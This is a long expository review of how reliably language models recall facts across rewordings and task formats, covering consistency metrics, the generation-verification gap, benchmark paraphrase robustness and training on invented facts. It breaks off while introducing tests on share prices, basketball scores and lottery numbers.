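# Factual knowledge in language models across prompts and tasks: how reliable it is and how far it can be edited

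## Facts, prompts and tasks

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text, from which it picks up facts. For example, any decent model will almost certainly continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". But the same model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, or write the right answer unaided and then pick the wrong option from a list. Researchers mostly study this using short facts about places, people and companies, and open models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Much of the older work used smaller models.

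### From a prompt to a probability

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer $l$ on the token at position $i$ as

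$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^{l-1}$ is the output vector of the layer below, and the layer adds two terms to it. The term $a_i^l$ comes from the attention heads. Each head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones and copies in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. Only the heads move information between positions, so if the vector at "is" comes to carry anything about France, a head brought it there. The term $f_i^l$ comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the MLP neurons. The models studied in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and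 Geva, 2026) have roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The model outputs a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

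The matrices are the model's parameters, and training sets their values. The model uses the same matrices to process a prompt about France and a prompt about sodium sulfide, without looking anything up. AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, describe facts as spread through the weights, so that changing one weight may disturb many facts at once.

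*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that fills a gap in a text using the words on both sides of it. Given "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the model assigned probabilities of about 17% to Rome, 17% to Florence, 15% to Naples, 9% to Milan and 8% to Bologna. The correct answer is Florence, which ranked behind Rome by a margin too small to show in the rounded figures. The top answer alone doesn't show how close the two were. BERT-large's wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as a city when the answer was a city or a company when it was a company. When asked for the developer of the Java toolkit JDK, its first five guesses were IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia, which did not include the correct answer, Oracle.

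### One fact, six prompts

Most of this research represents a fact as a deliberately narrow triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) requires every question in its test to have exactly one correct answer that stays the same over time. Elhelo and colleagues likewise excluded countries with more than one official language. Without such filters, two different answers could both be right, so disagreement between them would not be meaningful.

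To ask a model about a triple, researchers have to turn it into a prompt, and there are many ways to do this. Elhelo and colleagues use six, which the table shows in slightly shortened form.

| Task | Prompt for (France, capital, Paris) | Right answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | The capital city of France is | Paris | 0 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Complete the missing word: The capital city of France is ___. | Paris | 0 |
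| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Paris | 0 |
| Multiple choice | What is the capital city of France? 1) Paris 2) Hanoi 3) Brasília 4) Sofia | 1 | 0.25 |
| Choosing the wrong option | What is NOT the capital city of France? 1) Dublin 2) Paris | 1 | 0.5 |
| Judging a statement | True or false: The capital city of France is Paris. | True | 0.5 |

Completion, fill-in-the-blank and the open question are generation tasks, because the model has to produce "Paris" itself. The other three are discrimination tasks, in which the prompt contains the answer or a candidate for it and the model has to choose or judge. Judging a single statement is also called verification. Calderon and colleagues think that moving from generation to verification tests a distinct form of factual knowledge.

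The chance level is the score a model would get by guessing in the right format. Comparisons between tasks need to account for it, because 60% correct is a respectable score on open questions but barely better than guessing on true-or-false ones. Elhelo and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the model's probability $p$ for the right answer to $(p-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the chance level. Their threshold of 0.6 on the corrected score corresponds to a raw probability of 0.6 for an open question, 0.7 for multiple choice with four options and 0.8 for a true-or-false judgment.

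A model can score without knowledge by guessing blindly, but it might also favor option 1 or answer "True" to everything. To cancel out these biases, Elhelo and colleagues put the right answer in every position in the list and pair each true statement with a false one.

Generation tasks have a subtler version of the problem, because assuming a chance level of zero makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is. Petroni and colleagues calculated the score for always giving a relation's most common answers, whatever the subject. On T-REx, their collection of some 34,000 facts from the public knowledge base Wikidata, this method would score up to 22%, which makes BERT-large's 32% much less impressive than it would be against zero. For one-to-one relations such as "capital of", the method scores under 2%, since countries rarely share a capital, while BERT-large got 74.5%. Capitals are therefore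 a fairly clean test of knowledge, and a better one than relations in which a few answers cover most subjects.

Rewording a prompt is different from changing its task. "What is the capital city of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?" are paraphrases because they ask for the same information and require the model to do the same thing with it. Turning the question into multiple choice changes what the model has to do, even if the question's wording stays the same. Elhelo and colleagues use the same ten question wordings per relation for their multiple-choice and open-question prompts, and their completion and fill-in-the-blank prompts also share wordings with each other. This lets them vary the task while keeping the core wording fixed.

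A change of wording that looks trivial to a human reader can greatly affect whether a model produces the right answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M, a model of 410 million parameters, on statements about the capitals of invented countries. It completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time but never produced the right name after "- Capital of X:", even though the task of naming the capital was the same.

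Writing an answer and judging one are clearly different tasks, but it is sometimes harder to tell a different task from a different wording. Completing a sentence and filling a blank at its end both require the model to write "Paris", so they could be called two wordings of one task. However, the fill-in-the-blank prompt includes an instruction and a prescribed answer format, while completion uses bare text. Bare text suits a model trained only on raw text better than one later tuned for chat, so Elhelo and colleagues drop completion in their experiments on chat-tuned models.

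### The comparison with knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a database of triples. Its users ask for (France, capital, X) and get back the value of X. Petroni and colleagues proposed in 2019 that language models might do the same job, with the advantages that nobody has to design a schema of permitted relations or label data, and users can ask about any relation that language can express. They counted a model as knowing a triple if it could fill in the object in a sentence expressing it. By that measure BERT-large scored 32.3% on T-REx, close to the 33.8% scored by a knowledge base that they built by running an automatic extraction system over text, even though they had given the extraction system generous help in matching names.

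In "Language Models as Knowledge Bases?", Petroni et al. (2019) wrote one sentence template per relation and granted that another template might have done better or worse. They therefore argued that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows. They defended using a single template by comparing it to a knowledge base, which also has only one key for each relation, so a user who asks for "is-working-for" when the key is "works-for" gets nothing.

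The analogy with a database is imperfect because a database returns nothing when it has no match for a query, and the user notices. A language model has a probability distribution for any prompt and will usually give a fluent answer, even to awkward wording. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) draws the same contrast between a knowledge base, which gives a precise answer or a null response, and a model predicting probable tokens, which can give a plausible but wrong answer.

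Besides returning nothing when it holds nothing, a good database keeps each fact, such as (France, capital, Paris), in one record. Requests for the capital may come in different forms from a web page, a printed report or a search box, but the software translates them all into queries on that record. If the record wrongly holds "Prague", every answer is "Prague", and one correction fixes them all. Engineers call this a single source of truth. It requires careful design, and databases can lack it. If a personnel table repeats an employee's address on several rows and a clerk updates only some of them, queries return different addresses depending on which row they reach.

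AlKhamissi and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "Albert Einstein was born in" and "The hometown of Albert Einstein is". A user of a knowledge base maps both to (Albert Einstein, BornIn, X) and gets one city. A language model has no such mapping step and may give two different cities. The prompts are not quite equivalent, since people do not always grow up where they were born. Exact paraphrases are hard to write, and some of the inconsistency that researchers measure may come from differences in meaning between prompts.

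*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) argued that models cannot replace explicit knowledge bases but could help people build and maintain them. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) later built one from a language model's output in *GPTKB 2.0*. They prompted the model for triples, then prompted it again about every new entity that turned up, and collected 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. Human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples true and 2% false. Because the triples are stored in a database, the same query always returns the same answer. The model's output was less consistent, and Hu and colleagues had to work out that 128 different names in it all meant the United States of America.

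The matching property for the model itself is task-invariance, which means that a fact available on one task is available on every other task the model can do. The definition is limited to tasks the model can do because a model that has not yet learned to handle multiple-choice questions will fail them whatever facts it knows. Elhelo and colleagues, who introduced the term, also require that the answers draw on the same internal source. Their experiments on OLMo and Gemma models are evidence against task-invariance in both senses. The distinction matters because a model could store a fact twice, once for each of two tasks, and answer both correctly until someone changed only one copy, as with the repeated addresses in the personnel table.

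### Agreement, truth and change

Studies can test whether a model's answers agree with each other, whether they are true, and whether changing one changes the others. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the other two.

A model that answers all six prompts in the table as though the capital of France were Lyon is perfectly consistent and always wrong. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a knowledge base can also be consistently wrong. Zheng and colleagues looked for this pattern in 26 models by taking the answer a model had given to an open question, placing it among similar wrong options in 20 multiple-choice questions, and counting how often the model chose it again. Their score measures agreement between two tasks, whereas many consistency scores compare paraphrases. Llama 3 70B could get more questions right than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it also gave more wrong answers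 and repeated them more consistently. Zheng and colleagues count that against a model, because on their criteria a reliable model is consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong.

Testing whether a model's factual knowledge can be changed requires editing the model, because prompting alone cannot show this. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) describes what to check after an edit, using the statement "A viper is a vertebrate". If the model is edited so that it classifies this statement as false, it should also classify the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" as false, and its output for "A viper has a brain", which follows from the original statement, should change accordingly. Its output on whether vipers are venomous should not change, even though that statement is also about vipers, and neither should its output on whether Chile is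 a country.

A model can give matching answers on every task and still fail an editing test. It may have learned separately to write "Paris" after an open question and to pick "Paris" from a list, and its answers will match as long as both are correct. If an engineer then edits the model so that it writes "Lyon", but it still picks "Paris" from the list, the earlier agreement was not evidence that both answers came from a single record.

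## How answers change when a question is reworded

Petroni and colleagues gave each relation a single sentence template, so their scores could not show how much a model's answers depended on the template. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They started from the same templates and collected 328 for 38 relations, almost nine per relation, using an earlier set of paraphrases, sentences from Wikipedia and their own knowledge of English. One pair is "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___", and a model is inconsistent if it fills one gap with NBC and the other with ABC.

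Elazar and colleagues tested seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, all of which fill gaps in a text. When the gap calls for the name of a television network, such a model may well answer "TV", which is reasonable English but not a network's name. The researchers therefore let the models choose only among answers that were correct for at least one item in their data for the same relation. This makes the task easier, so unrestricted answers would probably have agreed less often across rewordings.

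Their consistency score is the share of template pairs for a fact that produce matching answers. With $n$ templates there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so nine templates make 36. Suppose seven of the nine produce one answer and the other two produce another. Then 21 pairs match among the seven and one matches among the two, so the score is 22 out of 36, or 61%. BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models, scored 61.1% on average, and ALBERT-base, the least consistent, scored 49.8%. Scores varied widely between relations.

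BERT-large gave the right answer for 48.1% of facts with the original template, 65.7% with at least one template, and 29.5% with all of them. Petroni and colleagues claim that a single-template score is a lower bound on knowledge. This is true if a right answer with one wording is enough to count as knowledge, but of the facts that BERT-large got right with the original template, it got more than a third wrong with at least one other template.

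### Scoring a set of wordings

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 13 newer models that write free-form answers. Four are from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), and the other nine are open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters). The questions came from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA (short, hard questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), and two mathematical ones, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder problems).

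Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write the paraphrases, with hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "be polite". They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the two questions asked for the same thing, and a second, smaller model checked that each implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgments matched the automatic ones for 92% of GSM8K pairs and 98% of TruthfulQA pairs.

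The models used deterministic decoding, always outputting the most probable next token. The same prompt then produces the same answer every time, so random sampling cannot explain different answers to two wordings. Other models graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Mathematical answers were graded only as right or wrong.

The measures are easiest to follow on a small invented example, with five questions in five wordings each.

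| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | right | right | right | right | right |
| Capital of Australia | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Capital of Turkey | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Capital of Palau | wrong | wrong | declined | wrong | wrong |
| Capital of Canada | right | right | right | wrong | right |

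| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | questions right in the original wording | 3 of 5 |
| Average accuracy | right answers across all wordings | 14 of 25 |
| Majority accuracy | questions whose most common result is "right" | 3 of 5 |
| Mismatch rate | questions whose original result differs from the most common one | 2 of 5 |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | of the questions right originally, those whose most common result is not "right" | 1 of 3 |
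| Flip rate, wrong to right | of the questions not right originally, those whose most common result is "right" | 1 of 2 |
| Conflict rate | questions with at least two different results | 4 of 5 |
| Right in at least one wording | | 4 of 5 |
| Right in every wording | | 1 of 5 |

Original accuracy and majority accuracy are both 60% because the changes on two of the five questions cancel out. For Australia, the model's original answer was right and its majority answer was wrong, while for Turkey the original was wrong and the majority was right. Palau adds to the conflict rate although the model never got it right.

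### Factual questions and mathematics

Rewording changed average accuracy on the two factual benchmarks by at most 3.9 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. Results for individual questions were much less stable. The table gives percentages from Faghih and colleagues for four of the models.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Average | At least one wording | Every wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
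| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 19.1 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 32B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 15.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 13.1 | 17.2 |

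GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA closely resemble the invented example. The flip rates imply that it lost about 45 of the roughly 400 questions it had originally got right and gained about 46 of those it had missed, so its majority accuracy was only 0.1 points above its original accuracy. Gains and losses do not always balance, as GPT-4o lost about 66 questions and gained about 30.

Faghih and colleagues summarize their results by saying that up to 23% of questions changed their correctness label and that up to 47% of paraphrase sets held conflicting labels. For factual questions these figures overstate how often a right answer turned wrong or the reverse, because "not attempted" is one of the labels. Qwen 3 0.6B got none of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording and still had a mismatch rate of 9%, since it moved between answering wrongly and declining. Qwen 3 1.7B had conflicting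 labels on 47% of SimpleQA questions but got only 2.4% of them right in any wording. Counting only changes between right and not right, the flip rates imply that rewording changed 8% to 14% of TruthfulQA questions, depending on the model, and at most about 9% of SimpleQA questions. (A switch from declining to a wrong answer still matters to the person asking.)

In mathematics, a mismatch always means a change in correctness. The mismatch rate ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4.1 mini to 17.7% for Qwen 3 0.6B on GSM8K, and from 4.1% to 23.3% for the same two models on MATH-500. Conflict rates reached 48% on GSM8K and 32% on MATH-500. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. On MATH-500, changes ranged from a 7.3-point drop to a 3.2-point gain.

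Some of the consistent fall on GSM8K is probably due to bad paraphrases, given that human reviewers disagreed with the automatic checks on almost 8% of the pairs. A paraphrase that drops a number from a word problem will lower a model's score whatever its abilities. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1 mini's mismatch rate halved to 1.4%, but Qwen 3 0.6B's stayed near 19%. Bad paraphrases may therefore explain much of the small instability of strong models on this benchmark, but very little of the large instability of weak ones. The paper's tables also give different figures for how often GPT-4.1 solved a GSM8K problem in every wording (70.0% and 87.2%), so that measure is safer to use for the factual benchmarks.

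Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and the models were more consistent with thinking (text written before the final answer). But while thinking lowered the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA at all six sizes, it raised the rate on SimpleQA at four of them, including from 15.0% to 20.5% for the 32B model.

Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording as evidence that the model has the knowledge, because a lucky guess is unlikely when the model can write anything. This is reasonable when the answer is an obscure surname, but weaker when the question has only a few plausible answers. The share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording also rises as wordings are added, while the share answered correctly in every wording falls, so studies that use different numbers of paraphrases are not directly comparable.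 Extra attempts can also produce more errors. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering, its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### A study that found no effect

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They wrote two versions of each question about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one close to the article's wording and one more conversational. For example, one question starts "What is the name of the bassist who" in the first version and "Who was the bassist that formed the band" in the second. They compared success on the two versions for 13 models: Gemini 2.5 and 3 (Pro and Flash of each), GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Testing each model with and without thinking on four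 kinds of question gave 104 comparisons. None showed a significant effect of phrasing after correction for the number of tests.

These tests can miss flips that cancel out. Calderon and colleagues counted each question as a success or a failure and compared the distribution of success under each phrasing. With only two possible outcomes, that distribution depends only on the success rate. Suppose a model gets 150 of the 2,150 facts right only in the first phrasing and another 150 right only in the second. The phrasing changes the result for 14% of the facts, but the success rates are identical, so the test finds no difference. Something close to this happened with GPT-4.1, which is in both studies. Its 45 losses and 46 gains on SimpleQA would also look like no effect.

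The correction also makes smaller imbalances hard to detect. Calderon and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which strictly limits false positives across many tests. With 104 tests, a single real effect would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. If 300 facts flipped, a test comparing the phrasings fact by fact would reach that level only if losses and gains differed by at least about 68 facts, or 3 percentage points. Most of the changes in average factual accuracy that Faghih and colleagues found are smaller than this.

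The two studies also differ in how they obtained answers. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers per question at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and counted a success if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. A model might answer a question correctly 52% of the time in one wording and 48% in the other, and give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Deterministic decoding would then always produce the right answer in the first wording and the wrong one in the second. With eight samples, the model needs at least five correct answers, which happens 41% of the time in the first wording and 32% in the second. Across many such questions, the gap between wordings would be 9 points with sampling and 100 with deterministic decoding.

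Sampling does not make the verdict on any one of these facts stable, though. Sampled answers would get different verdicts 47% of the time across the two wordings and 48% of the time when the same wording is asked twice. A study that samples answers therefore needs to repeat the original wording to measure how many flips come from chance alone. Deterministic decoding removes these chance flips, but a tiny shift in probability can then change the answer. The rates that Faghih and colleagues report are right for a user who gets a single deterministic answer, but they don't measure how far the underlying probabilities moved.

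I think the null result is good evidence that neither style of question is much easier for these models overall, but very weak evidence that individual answers stay the same when a question is reworded.

### Benchmark scores and rankings

Benchmarks usually ask each question in one wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models on the original questions and the paraphrases, keeping the answer options and their order the same. The models ranged from BLOOM with 560 million parameters to Mistral Large, and included Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer varied across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

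Lunardi and colleagues simulated 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking one wording at random for each question, to see how rewording affects scores. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original than on the simulated versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

One possible reason is that models saw the original questions during training and partly memorized them. Lunardi and colleagues found that older benchmarks tended to show more of these drops, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Faulty paraphrases would also lower scores. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found drops of 6 to 10 points for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on school science questions, with more answers changing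 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But each model was tested on paraphrases written by the other, and he found on inspection that some had added or left out information. Memorization and faulty paraphrases would both cause more losses than gains, so a lower score alone doesn't show which is responsible. Neither explains why rewording also turns many wrong answers into right ones.

Rewording the questions changed the models' rankings much less than their scores. Lunardi and colleagues compared the rankings on the original and reworded questions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so about 95% or more of model pairs kept their order. Much of this stability is to be expected, because average scores ranged from 24% to 87% and most pairs were not close. A top model's one-point lead over another could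 still depend on the wording.

Consistency and accuracy were positively correlated only among the larger models. The correlation was 0.79 for models above 15 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller ones. Several of the smallest models scored about 24%, which is close to chance. A model can get such a score while being perfectly consistent if it always picks option 1.

There is less evidence on newer models. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, asked 1,500 factual questions in two wordings as a screening test for a study of conversational pressure. Qwen 3.5 9B answered 19.1% of the questions correctly in both wordings, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 20.9%, but these figures don't separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it produces in only one wording.

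*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested translation rather than paraphrase. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered 433 engineering questions in two languages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the languages, but each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Translation changes a question far more than a paraphrase does, and some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, it is clear that large, recent models can also change individual answers in ways that cancel out in the total score.

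## Producing an answer and judging one

"What is the capital of France?" requires a model to generate an answer, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" requires it to verify one. A model may succeed at one task and fail at the other, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reported that models sometimes give contradictory answers on the two tasks, and proposed further training to make their answers consistent.

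To answer the open question, a model has to choose every token of the answer correctly from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. If the answer is three tokens long and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 at each step, it will write the whole answer only 51% of the time. To judge a statement, it only has to make "yes" more probable than "no", and a weak association between the subject and the proposed answer may be enough for that. Similarly, people can often recognize a name on a list that they could not recall on their own.

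Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one, though. When a model writes an answer, it has to choose one candidate, so a model that gives Paris a probability of 60% and Lyon 30% will usually write "Paris". If it judges each city separately, it can answer yes to both.

### Facts and proofs

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) treats the gap between producing and judging factual answers as separate from the one in mathematics, where checking a proof is often easier than finding it. A completed Sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, since one only has to look for repeated numbers in the rows, columns and boxes, though filling in the grid may take a long search. The sentence "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" contains no evidence of whether it is true, so a model without a search tool must rely on something it learned in training or guess.

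In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of problem on Qwen 2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and rated them itself, and the researchers measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers it rated well. On small Sudoku puzzles, this raised the 72B model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. The smaller models gained almost nothing, so even an easy check doesn't help a model that can't carry it out. On factual questions, the gain was under one percentage point at every size.

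*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of 37 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. It also found that mathematical and logical tasks benefit most from verification, so a model's skill at checking proofs is poor evidence of how well it judges facts.

### How to score a judgment

A model that says "yes" to everything would get full marks on a test containing only true statements. Rejecting everything would likewise score well if most of the statements were false. In *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI models from o3-mini to o3 answered 500 very hard exam questions and judged each other's answers. As the models improved, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering. But few of the answers were right, so a model that rejected all of them would also have scored well at judging.

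Davidson and colleagues score true and false candidates separately and then combine them. For a subject $x$ and relation $r$, let $y^*$ be the true answer and $\tilde{y}$ a false one, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that a user proposes a false answer. The generation score $U_G$ and verification score $U_V$ are averages over facts:

$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y^* \mid x, r)\right]$$

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P(\text{no} \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\right]$$

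$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

The last line subtracts the score of a model that always gives whichever verdict is right more often. Davidson and colleagues report that, for basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right final score 50% of the time, accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. The table shows how useful this performance is to different users.

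| Share of false proposals ($\alpha$) | $U_V$ | Score for a constant verdict | $U_V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.808 | 0.9 | −0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.840 | 0.5 | 0.340 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.872 | 0.9 | −0.028 |

GPT 5.4 is useful for judging proposed answers when half of them are wrong, but when nine in ten are right, it does worse than accepting them all.

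Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games and Alice is right. If the model judges their two scores independently, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. It accepts both 10% of the time and rejects both 18% of the time.

The corrected verification score cannot exceed 0.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with the generation score. Elhelo and colleagues' rescaling for chance solves this. The verification score of 0.84 becomes (0.84 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.68, which is still clearly above the generation score of 0.50.

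The result also depends on which false answers the model has to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for Volvo Buses, 0.98 for BMW Group and almost zero for the carmaker Stellantis. Its verification score at $\alpha = 0.5$ is therefore 0.99 when Stellantis is the false candidate, but 0.50, the same as guessing, when BMW Group is.

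Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. To get difficult false candidates, they sampled 1,000 answers per question from the model itself. They ranked these candidates by the probability of generating each one and by the probability of "True" when the model judged it. For every model and relation, judging ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than generation did. Both methods rank the same candidates, so the comparison needs no correction for guessing and is probably the cleanest evidence of a gap between producing and judging answers on real facts.

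### Learning, forgetting and updating invented facts

Nobody knows how often a given real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts on politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each fact and trained models on these sentences alone. The training included no questions or true-or-false judgments about the facts.

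Davidson and colleagues used a smaller and a larger chat-tuned model from each of four open families: Llama 3.2 with 3 and 11 billion parameters, Phi-4 with 3.8 and 14 billion, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 14 billion. After every pass through the sentences, they tested the models on both tasks, with the models thinking before each answer. They asked for every judgment in two ways, "is the answer correct?" and "is the answer incorrect?", so that a habit of agreeing would not raise the score.

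All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points verification was well above chance while generation was near zero, which guessing cannot explain. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but Phi-4 3.8B still had one at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training sentences, fell smoothly throughout and gave no sign of when the gap opened or closed. (This fits a result from the training of OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, where Elhelo and colleagues found that facts acquired through generation tasks generally became available on other tasks too, but not the reverse.)

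The false statements in these tests may have been fairly easy to reject. They paired an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, so a model could reject them using what it already knew about malaria. A harder test would propose another invented medicine from the training sentences as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. Without that test, some of the early "yes" answers could mean only that the model had become familiar with both names.

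Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. Some of this difference comes from the scales, because a model that has forgotten the facts can score zero on generation but still scores about 50% on verification. However, verification levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts, so some knowledge must have survived. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern for real facts. Further training on example answers lowered the model's accuracy on open-ended quiz questions from 63.1% to 43.8% but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy.

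In the last experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and resumed training. The models then generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong, and news reports often don't either. For example, a report that a company has a new chief executive may not mention the previous one.

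Accepting both answers is a mistake only if they cannot both be true. A country has one head of government at a time, but a disease may have two cures, and a model that learns of a second cure can correctly still accept the first. The result is therefore strong evidence that changing what a model writes can leave its judgment of the old answer unchanged, but weaker evidence that the model accepts contradictions.

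### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 to see whether large commercial models behave similarly. Because they could not control or inspect these models' training data, they chose facts from 2002 to 2024 that the press had probably covered to different degrees. They expected closing values of the S&P 500 share index to have the most coverage, scores of NBA basketball games less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers the least. They also assumed that the web holds more text about recent events. They paired each fact with an open question, a true statement and a false statement with slightly altered numbers.

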